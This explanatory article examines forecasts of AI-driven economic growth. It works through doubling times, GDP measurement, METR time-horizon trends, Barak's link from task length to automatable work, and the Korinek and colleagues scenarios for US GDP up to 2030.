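# Economic growth under superintelligence: what doubling times imply and whether past growth rates set a limit

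## Growth rates, doubling times and what GDP counts

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces from one year to the next. In the richest countries it has been slow and fairly even. US income per person has risen by about 2% a year on average since 1870, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) shows, with the Great Depression and the Second World War as the visible interruptions. Some AI developers and researchers think AI will break this pattern, above all if it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most economists expect much less. The published claims lie very far apart:

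- Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, February 2026: 10 to 15% a year, according to the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*
- The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, June 2024: 30% a year "and beyond", quite possibly several doublings a year.
- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, August 2026: economic doublings in the 2030s, in a post that Moll and Imas quote.
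- The entrepreneur Elon Musk, September 2026: US growth of about 4% in 2027, up from about 2%, in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027* (2026).
- Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, April 2024: less than 2% in total over ten years, going by the figures in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*.

These numbers are not directly comparable. Musk's is for a single country in a single year. Acemoglu's is an addition to the growth that would have happened anyway, and he calculated productivity, which is narrower than output. Douglas did not say how long each doubling would take. Moll and Imas read the post as meaning one doubling a year, though they themselves think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Amodei has given more than one range. In a February 2026 interview with the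 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he spoke of 10 to 20% a year and ruled out 300%.

The highest figures depend on a particular view of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of AI systems working at once, thinking far faster than people, easily solving problems that would hold up a human expert for decades, and soon running factories through robots. Much of the extra output would come from the size of this workforce, as well as from its better ideas.

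### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final products an economy produces in a year. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour that went into it isn't counted separately, because the price of the loaf already covers it. If all prices rise by 5% and nothing else changes, GDP in dollars also rises by 5%. Growth figures therefore nearly always refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation.

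Removing inflation is difficult because the economy's products have no common unit. Statisticians add up haircuts and computing by weighting each by its price. Suppose people spend $90 on haircuts and $10 on computing. The next year they get the same number of haircuts, while the quantity of computing doubles and its price halves. At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $110, or 10%. At the new prices, it rises from $95 to $100, or 5.3%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, makes both calculations and takes the geometric mean, here 7.6%. It repeats this with new prices for each pair of consecutive years, then multiplies the growth factors together to measure growth over longer periods.

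The weights change with prices and spending. If people spend $99 on haircuts and $1 on computing, the same doubling of computing raises real GDP by less than 0.8%. A technology such as AI can therefore multiply the quantity of some activity and barely raise real GDP, if people spend little on that activity or come to spend little on it as its price falls.

GDP leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home, so a family that uses AI to plan its meals or teach its children may gain a lot without raising GDP. For this reason, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, assigns no monetary value to such use. Moll and Imas also warn that GDP may miss part of AI's effect on people's welfare. Modest GDP growth is therefore compatible with large changes in daily life, and expecting those changes is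 not by itself a reason to expect 30% growth.

### Whose growth, and where it comes from

GDP per person is GDP divided by population. If GDP grows by 3% and population by 1%, GDP per person grows by about 2%. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP.

A frontier economy already uses the best available technology, so it can grow richer per person only as technology and capital improve. The United States is the usual example. A poorer country can also achieve catch-up growth by installing machines and copying methods that others have already developed, and for a while it can grow much faster than the frontier. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) explains that many economists split the growth of gross world product (GWP) into growth per person at the frontier, catch-up growth and population growth. A claim that AI will raise growth in the United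 States is about growth per person at the frontier, which has stayed near 2% a year since 1900.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by its share of income. Labour earns about 60% of US income and capital about 40%. If the workforce grows by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%, the inputs alone account for 1.8% more output (0.6 × 1 plus 0.4 × 3). If output rises by 2.8%, the remaining 1% is TFP growth, which covers better methods, better organisation and anything else that gets more out of the same inputs.

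Cunningham quotes Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Output would rise by more than that, because higher productivity makes additional equipment worth buying. The mildest scenario in Korinek and colleagues' paper has a TFP effect of the same size, so it allows a rough conversion. In that scenario, AI raises TFP by 0.7% by 2030, and the capital stock ends up 2.3% larger than it would have been. At a weight of 0.4, the extra capital contributes another 0.9%, so GDP ends up 1.6% higher. Tim Harford's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) puts Acemoglu's figure at about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, or roughly 1% over a decade.

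### From a growth rate to a doubling time

An economy that grows at a rate r is (1 + r) times as large after one year, (1 + r)² times as large after two, and (1 + r)^T times as large after T years. It has doubled when

(1 + r)^T = 2.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 + r) = ln 2, and since ln 2 is 0.693,

T = 0.693 / ln(1 + r).

At 2% a year, the doubling time is ln(2)/ln(1.02), or 0.693/0.0198, which is 35 years. The last column shows the result of the same compounding over a fixed span.

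| Growth a year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 |

At low growth rates, dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate gives the approximate doubling time in years. The result is 35 years at 2% and ten years at 7%, the example Harford uses to make such rates concrete. At 30% the estimate is already noticeably too low, at 2.3 years instead of about 2.6.

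Growth percentages above 100 are also easy to misread. An economy that doubles has grown by 100%, and one that triples has grown by 200%. Aschenbrenner's "multiple doublings" in a year means at least two, which would make the economy four times as large. That is 300% growth, the figure that Amodei dismissed.

The rates in the table are compound rates, which compare output at the end of a year with output at the start. Economists often use a continuous rate instead, which treats growth as building on itself at every moment of the year. If r is the compound rate, the continuous rate is g = ln(1 + r), and the doubling time in years is 0.693 / g. At 2% the difference between the two rates is negligible, about two hundredths of a percentage point, but a continuous rate of 30% equals a compound rate of 35%.

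The difference between log and compound growth rates explains an apparent mistake in a prominent forecast. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that presents Korinek and colleagues' scenarios to the public, describes an extreme case in which GDP grows by 15% a year and doubles every 4.5 years. At a compound rate of 15%, doubling would take about five years. But the paper behind the page reports growth rates as log changes, and the exact figure is 15.4%. Dividing 0.693 by 0.154 gives a doubling time of 4.5 years, which is equivalent to compound growth of 16.6% a year.

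### Choosing a level first

Most people have little feel for how a growth rate compounds over time. Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how rich the country will be in, say, 15 years, and then working out the rate. If an economy becomes m times as large in n years, its annual growth rate is m^(1/n) − 1. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7% growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as it is today. Moll and Imas suspect that people who use this method arrive at much lower growth rates than people who name a rate directly.

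They are probably right about that, but the exercise only shows what a forecast implies. It gives no reason to think a tenfold rise is impossible.

They also point out that growth will not jump overnight from 2% to its new pace, so each slow year at the start raises the rate needed later. If the economy grows at 2% for the first five of the 15 years, it must grow by 6.1% a year over the remaining ten to double on time, and by nearly 25% a year to reach ten times its original size. A forecast that the economy will reach a given size by a given date therefore implies that growth near that date will be well above the average for the period.

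### Peaks, averages and lasting change

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP growth peaks at 15.4% over the twelve months up to the start of 2030, when the model ends. Over the whole period, GDP rises from an index of 100 in 2024 to 149.3, an average of about 6.9% a year. The economy therefore grows by half in six years, short of doubling. Anthropic's doubling every 4.5 years would require the final year's pace to continue through the early 2030s, beyond what the model covers. Musk's 4% is also for a single year and would be compatible with 2% growth the year after.

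How long fast growth can last depends on its cause. Some changes raise the level of output once. The economy grows faster until it reaches the new level, then returns to its old growth rate but remains richer than it would have been. Other changes raise the growth rate itself, so output moves further above its old path every year.

Cunningham summarises a 2023 forecast by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that includes both a one-off productivity gain and a lasting increase in productivity growth. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%, which they assume takes ten years. In their baseline without AI, productivity grows by 1.5% a year and is about 35% higher after 20 years. The one-off gain raises that to about 59%. In their more optimistic case, AI also speeds up innovation, adding a percentage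 point to annual productivity growth, and productivity nearly doubles over the same 20 years.

A few years of fast growth would not show whether AI had produced only a one-off gain or had also sped up innovation. During the first decade, growth would be about 3.2% a year with the one-off gain alone and 4.2% with faster innovation as well, a difference that ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide. The two cases would separate clearly only afterwards, when growth would fall back to 1.5% in the first and to 2.5% in the second.

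For forecasts of the next decade or two, the distinction between a one-off gain in output and a permanent rise in the growth rate may matter less than it seems. Aschenbrenner points out that in a standard growth theory, raising spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP would not raise the growth rate permanently, because new ideas get harder to find. It would still speed up growth for decades while the economy climbed to its new level. A large enough one-off gain can therefore produce very high growth rates for as long as most of these forecasts run.

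### Explosive growth

The largest growth claims are for explosive growth, which Davidson defines as GWP growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a stricter test: real GWP in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If world output fell from 100 to 60 in a disaster and recovered to 90 the next year, its 50% growth would pass a test based on the annual rate alone, but output would have to exceed 130 to pass the stricter test. Erdil and Besiroglu also require GWP to be measured by official statistics at least as good as those of today's frontier economies, including in how they account for new products.

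Both definitions refer to the world as a whole, so a boom in one place could not meet them. Amodei told Patel he worried that growth might reach 50% in Silicon Valley and places connected to it but change little elsewhere. A region that produces 2% of world output and grows at 50% adds one percentage point to GWP growth.

A single year of growth above the threshold meets either definition, though 15 such years would make the world economy about fifty times as large. Amodei expects growth of 10 to 20% a year, which would double output every four to seven years but would not count as explosive under either definition.

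## From a capability doubling time to the share of work AI can do

Forecasts of very fast growth often start from a trend in what AI can do. A widely cited one is the growth of the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, it seems to offer a way to estimate how much paid work AI can do. For example, if AI can handle day-long tasks now and month-long tasks in two years, a forecaster might estimate the share of paid work those tasks make up. The estimate depends on how fast the horizon grows and how much work a given horizon covers, and the evidence on growth is much better than the evidence on coverage.

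### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. The tasks took people from about a second to 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure as it stood in 2026. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI system gets the same instructions and attempts each task alone several times. A program marks each result as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI took.

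The next step, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, is to fit a logistic curve for each AI system. If a task takes people t minutes and the system succeeds with probability p, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

A more capable system has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the system reaches only on shorter tasks. The computer scientist Boaz Barak's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, November 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. These figures imply that each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little under half.

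### Seven months, then less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. They also saw signs of faster growth in 2024, but had data on only a few models. METR revised its task set in January 2026, and the newer data strengthened the evidence for faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for 2025 models alone. A doubling time of 3.5 months is roughly tenfold growth a year.

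In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. At the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) considered the forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

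METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon is now eight times that of Opus 4.5, or three doublings.

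AI time horizons are far less certain than their doubling time. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. In the November set, most human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the January-style analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR's strongest engineers worked on the hardest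 tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

Doublings of the time horizon also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

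### What the measure leaves out

Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering or AI research, which employ a small part of the workforce. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. Barak reads the results as broadly consistent with exponential growth in time horizons, sometimes at a faster rate. But the horizons differ between fields, so a horizon of one work week in software doesn't imply the same horizon in law or nursing.

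The tasks also come with full instructions and a program that checks for success, and much paid work has neither. For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. On this task Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models are improving here too, but there are too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time.

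OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. If success varies this much with the kind of task, task length alone is a poor guide to which jobs AI can take over.

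An employer can use a system with a 50% success rate if its work is quick to check and its mistakes do little harm, as is often true of software. Where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, a person still has to do the task or redo it, and even the 80% horizon may overstate the length of tasks AI can take over.

### Barak's derivation

To get from horizons to work, Barak assumes that within an industry or job, the fraction of tasks that take a person at least T hours shrinks in proportion to 1/T. If 40% of tasks take an hour or more, 20% take two hours or more and 10% take four. Suppose AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The share of tasks it cannot do is then inversely proportional to the horizon, and each time the horizon doubles, this share halves. (Barak's text has "proportional", which must be a slip.)

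If the share AI cannot do is u₀ at the start and the horizon doubles every D months, the share left after t months is

u(t) = u₀ × 2^(−t/D).

Barak uses a doubling time of six months for simplicity. Once AI can do half the tasks, the share it can't do falls to 25% after six months, 12.5% after a year, 6.25% after 18 months and 3.1% after two years. AI can then do 31/32 of the tasks, or about 97%.

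Other doubling times give very different schedules:

| Horizon doubles every | Left after 1 year (from 50%) | Left after 2 years | Time from 50% left to 3.1% | Time from 90% left to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.1% | 0.2% | 1 year | 10 months |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 3.1% | 2 years | 19 months |
| 12 months | 25% | 12.5% | 4 years | 3.2 years |
| 24 months | 35% | 25% | 8 years | 6.3 years |

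The doubling time also determines when the 50% point arrives. If AI needs a horizon 16 times today's before it can do half the tasks in some field, the wait is one year with a three-month doubling time and eight years with a 24-month one. A shorter doubling time makes the change itself faster too. With a three-month doubling time, a profession could go from 10% automatable to 90% automatable in less than a year, while with a 24-month one the same change would take longer than most university degrees.

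### How much the 1/T assumption matters

Barak calls the assumption "very rough and not really justified", and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the fraction of tasks longer than T shrinks in proportion to 1/T^k, where Barak's case is k = 1. The share of tasks AI still can't do after time t is then u₀ × 2^(−kt/D), so halving k has the same effect as doubling the doubling time D. METR's data put D within a fairly narrow range for software, but Barak has no data for k.

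Another problem with counting tasks is that employers pay for hours. If the number of tasks longer than T is proportional to 1/T, there are half as many tasks between two and four hours long as between one and two hours, but each takes about twice as long, so the two groups contain the same amount of working time. Each doubling of the horizon therefore reduces the share of working time AI cannot do by the same amount. If tasks range from one minute to a working year of 2,000 hours, there are about 17 doublings, each worth about 6% of all working time. Four doublings would reduce the share AI cannot do from 50% to 26%, compared with 3.1% by Barak's count of tasks.

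The share could also follow an S-curve. If most tasks have middling lengths and few are very short or very long, the share would rise slowly at first, quickly as AI's horizon passed through the middling lengths, and then slowly again. Or the share could stall. Barak puts cognitive labour at 30% of GDP or more, about half of what all labour earns, and notes that nobody knows whether robots are improving on a similar exponential. Until they do, much physical work would stay out of reach, however long AI's horizon became.

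Here is what each assumption leaves, starting from 50% and with the horizon doubling every six months:

| Assumed link between horizon and work | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining share halves with each doubling (Barak) | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Tasks fall off more slowly (k = 0.5) | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| S-curve: bell-shaped spread of task lengths, standard deviation of three doublings | 25% | 9% | 0.4% |
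| Equal working hours in each doubling, one minute to one year | 38% | 26% | 3% |
| Remaining share halves towards a floor of 20% | 27.5% | 22% | 20% |

With the same doubling time throughout, the share left after two years ranges from 3% to 26%. That range is about as wide as the one in the earlier table, which came from changing the doubling time from 6 months to 24. The differences matter a good deal for GDP, because tasks that AI cannot do may limit the value of those it can.

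The slower cases fit the historical record better. Barak points out that over the past 80 years the share of tasks that machines perform has grown roughly linearly, at single-digit percentages a year, and that exponential decay of the human share would break with that record. Later in the post, Barak suggests that automating about 9% of the remaining tasks each year may be more reasonable. At that rate, the human share would take 29 years to fall from 50% to 3.1%, instead of two.

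The historical rate comes from machines that each did a narrow range of tasks and had to be designed one at a time, so it isn't a firm limit on a general technology. But the two-year figure implies a break from that rate, which needs to be justified. Exponential growth in the horizon doesn't justify it without some assumption about how work is spread across task lengths.

### A penalty for messy work

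Barak accepts that AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks and suggests that this "messiness tax" may be a constant. If AI's horizon on messy work is always a tenth of its benchmark horizon, it reaches any given length later, after the benchmark horizon has grown tenfold from that length. That takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months at six months each. In general, dividing the horizon by m causes a delay of D × log₂(m), where D is the doubling time, but the takeover is just as abrupt once it begins.

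Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the penalty with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, extrapolations in the style of METR's chart gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which means a delay of two and a half years at Barak's pace or 18 months at METR's latest one.

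That may overstate the penalty. Naam compared the internal figures with estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than with METR measurements of the same models. Critics have questioned that choice and suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The gap also looks smaller at 50% success. If OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is perhaps two to four hours, or a twentieth to a tenth of a 40-hour week.

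Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations. A growing penalty lengthens the doubling time on real work. If the benchmark horizon doubles three times a year while the penalty doubles once, the horizon on real work doubles every six months instead of every four. Four months of data from one company cannot establish such a trend, but measuring it would do the most to settle how quickly benchmark gains reach ordinary work.

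### If growth in computing power slows

As horizons have grown, AI developers have rapidly increased their spending on computing power, but they cannot keep multiplying it every year forever. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how slower growth in computing power would affect horizons. In their model, a system's horizon depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power. Because horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would too.

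Whitfill and colleagues then applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. That delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth falls in the slow period. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose with training computation at a similar rate in both, with some levelling off at the top. They regard this as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

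These dates now look too late. Growing from a work week to a month takes about two doublings, so at 3.6 months each the 50% horizon would reach a month in mid-2027, well before even the 2029 date in the no-slowdown case. The strict proportionality also looks doubtful. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in computing costs, largely because developers expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. It forecast a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training used a sizeable part of the computing budget. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

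The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more computing power. Still, if chips become the constraint, the tasks that AI reaches last would be delayed most. In Barak's calculation, if the doubling time lengthens from six months to twelve after the first year, AI still cannot do 6.25% of tasks after two years, and that share does not fall to 3.1% until the end of the third.

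### Going straight from usage or computing power to GDP

Some forecasts don't consider which work AI can do. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest, inferred double-digit GDP growth from a 25-fold rise in the use of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. That inference depends on how much output rises with token use. Suppose the 25-fold rise takes a year and accounts for all growth in that year. GDP grows by 10% if every tenfold increase in tokens adds about 7% to output, and by 2% if it adds 1.4%. We can't tell from token use alone which figure is right.

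Tokens are mostly an input, like flour in bread, and add to GDP only through the final product. Their number can also rise for reasons that have little to do with output, such as a model writing out longer reasoning or an agent retrying a failed task. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, but the resulting research could be worth more or less than that. Barak notes that the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling tenfold or more a year. If token use rises 25-fold while the price per token falls to a tenth, spending on tokens rises only 2.5-fold.

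In the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly inferred from exponential growth in computing that economic growth would speed up. Kurzweil estimated that computing power per dollar was by then doubling every year. At that rate, a dollar would have bought almost 17 million times as much computing in 2025 as in 2001. Barak's figure for Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips, is a slower 40% a year, which still gives a more than 3,000-fold increase over the same 24 years. Yet US economic growth slowed. Real GDP grew by roughly 2% a year over that period, or about two thirds in total, compared with a little over 3% a year in the two decades before 2001.

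Barak offers two explanations for why rapid progress in computing left economic growth near its old rate. People remained the bottleneck in work that computers could not do, and new ideas became harder to find, so each one took more technology and effort. Like computing power, benchmark scores don't measure economic output, since a model can pass a test without anyone wanting the result, checking it or building it into a product. AI may ease the human bottleneck more than earlier computers did, because it can take over some of the work that people used to do alongside computers.

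## From automated tasks to GDP: three scenarios for 2030

How much AI raises GDP depends on the share of work it can do, how much of that work people hand over to it, how much cheaper the work becomes, and what the economy does with the labour it frees. Economists often start with the cost savings, using a result called Hulten's theorem. The theorem underlies both Acemoglu's estimate of almost no extra growth and the first step of the Anthropic scenario in which growth reaches 15%.

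### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Suppose an economy spends 2% of its GDP on reviewing contracts, and AI makes each review a quarter cheaper. The same reviews now use up 0.5% of GDP less in labour and equipment, which can produce something else. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by about 0.5%. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that the same sum works for any number of tasks:

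Δ ln TFP ≈ Σ ωᵢ × sᵢ,

where ωᵢ is task i's share of total costs and sᵢ is the proportional fall in its cost. The result holds for almost any production technology, as long as the economy uses its resources efficiently and doubling every input doubles output. But it is an approximation for small changes. It uses the cost shares from before AI, and those shares shift once some tasks become much cheaper.

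Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on TFP by multiplying the share of the economy it would affect by the average cost saving. Drawing on earlier studies, he took about 20% of US work to be exposed to AI and assumed that using AI would be profitable for about 23% of that work within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with AI assistants suggested savings of about 27% of labour costs, or 15.4% of all costs. The estimated gain in TFP is therefore 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071, or 0.71% over ten years.

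At the same saving per task, a 10% rise in TFP would require AI to do about 65% of the economy's work. Anyone who expects a much larger gain than Acemoglu does must think that AI will do far more of the work, save far more on each task, or both. The experiments tested systems from 2023 or earlier, which is some reason to expect both.

### The inputs of the Anthropic model

Korinek and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the United States up to the start of 2030, and add what happens to capital and to displaced workers. They divide work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as one review. The main inputs are:

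- The affected task share, m, is the fraction of human work that AI affects, weighted by pay. Only cognitive occupations count (management, professional, sales and office jobs), so m can't exceed 62.4%.
- The diffusion share, d, is the fraction of instances of those tasks for which people actually use AI.
- The log gain per task, a, is the fall in cost per instance, in logs. If a is 0.45, the cost falls to e^(−0.45), or 64% of its old level, and productivity on the task rises by 57%.
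- The automation share, ψ, is the fraction of AI-performed instances that AI does outright. In the rest, AI helps a person.
- The new-task ratio, ρ, is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI automates.
- The elasticity of capital supply, ε, is the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1% rise in the rent that capital earns.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
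|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected task share, m | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share, d | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of human work done with AI, m × d | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Log gain per task, a | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share, ψ | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task, ρ | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Capital supply, ε | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

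The 2026 values for m and d are loosely based on data, while the 2030 values are assumptions. The 14% for m reflects the work tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude, with half weight for tasks where Claude only assists. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues set d at 10% because those firms used it for few tasks and only some of the time.

The extreme scenario is quite cautious about how fast AI comes to affect cognitive work. The share that AI doesn't affect falls from 78% to 20% in three and a half years, halving about every 21 months. On Barak's assumptions, it would halve every six months or less. But even if AI could do all cognitive work by 2030, m × d would rise only from 30% to 37% if diffusion stayed at 60%.

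### From cost savings to TFP

Because m measures shares of pay, and labour earns 60% of income, Hulten's theorem becomes

Δ ln TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a.

For the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, a rise of about 3%, while the exact solution is 0.029. For the extreme scenario the formula gives 0.144, while the exact figure is about 0.122. The approximation overshoots because a task's weight shrinks as the task gets cheaper, as with computing in GDP.

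The modest scenario gives 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072, which matches Acemoglu's figure. It assumes that AI takes on work that makes up 2.4% of total costs, about half of Acemoglu's 4.6%, but saves more on each task and does so by 2030.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, fairly ordinary disagreements about each one produce a very large disagreement about the total. Compared with the modest scenario, the extreme scenario has an affected task share 2.5 times as large, a diffusion share three times as large and a log gain 2.7 times as large, which makes the total 20 times as large.

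### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

GDP rises by more than TFP because the economy also uses more capital. Higher productivity makes extra equipment worth buying, as with Acemoglu's estimate, and automation increases capital use further. When an AI system takes over contract reviews, computers do work that a person used to do, and once that person finds another job, the economy has the output of both. If AI only helps the person review contracts, the economy gets the cost saving but no extra worker.

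The paper's first-order formula for output per worker, compared with the no-AI path, is

Δ ln(Y/L) ≈ mda + (1 − ρ)ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ × (0.4/0.6) × Δ ln r.

The first term is the cost saving. The second is the work that moves from people to capital, after subtracting new human tasks. The third reduces the gain because tasks are complements: σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5, so spending shifts away from automated tasks as they become cheaper. The last term reflects the rise in r, the rent on capital, when everyone wants more of it:

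Δ ln r ≈ [mda + ((1 − ρ) − (1 − σ)a) × ψmd/0.4] / (ε + σ/0.6).

This gives a rise in the rent of 0.045 in the substantial scenario and 0.168 in the extreme one. The terms then add up as follows, in logs and with rounding:

| | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost saving | 0.054 | 0.240 |
| Work moved to capital | +0.068 | +0.270 |
| Spending shifts away from cheaper tasks | −0.020 | −0.108 |
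| Dearer capital | −0.015 | −0.056 |
| Total | 0.086 | 0.346 |
| Total as a percentage | 9% | 41% |
| Exact equations, everyone able to move to a new job | 9% | 43% |
| Published result, with unemployment | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The approximation is fairly accurate even in the extreme scenario. The published result is lower mainly because both the formula and the exact equations in the second-to-last row assume that displaced workers find new jobs. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030, and the economy loses their output. Korinek and colleagues also ran the extreme scenario with wages that adjust immediately. Cognitive workers then mostly keep their jobs, at wages 42% lower than without AI, and GDP rises by 36.6%. This is still less than 43% because many of them remain in occupations where demand for their work has fallen.

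How much work AI automates matters a good deal here, even though it doesn't affect TFP in Hulten's theorem. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives a gain of 41%, but it would give about 24% if AI helped people with all the same tasks and automated none of them.

These are the main results for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
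| Capital stock, above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP, above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
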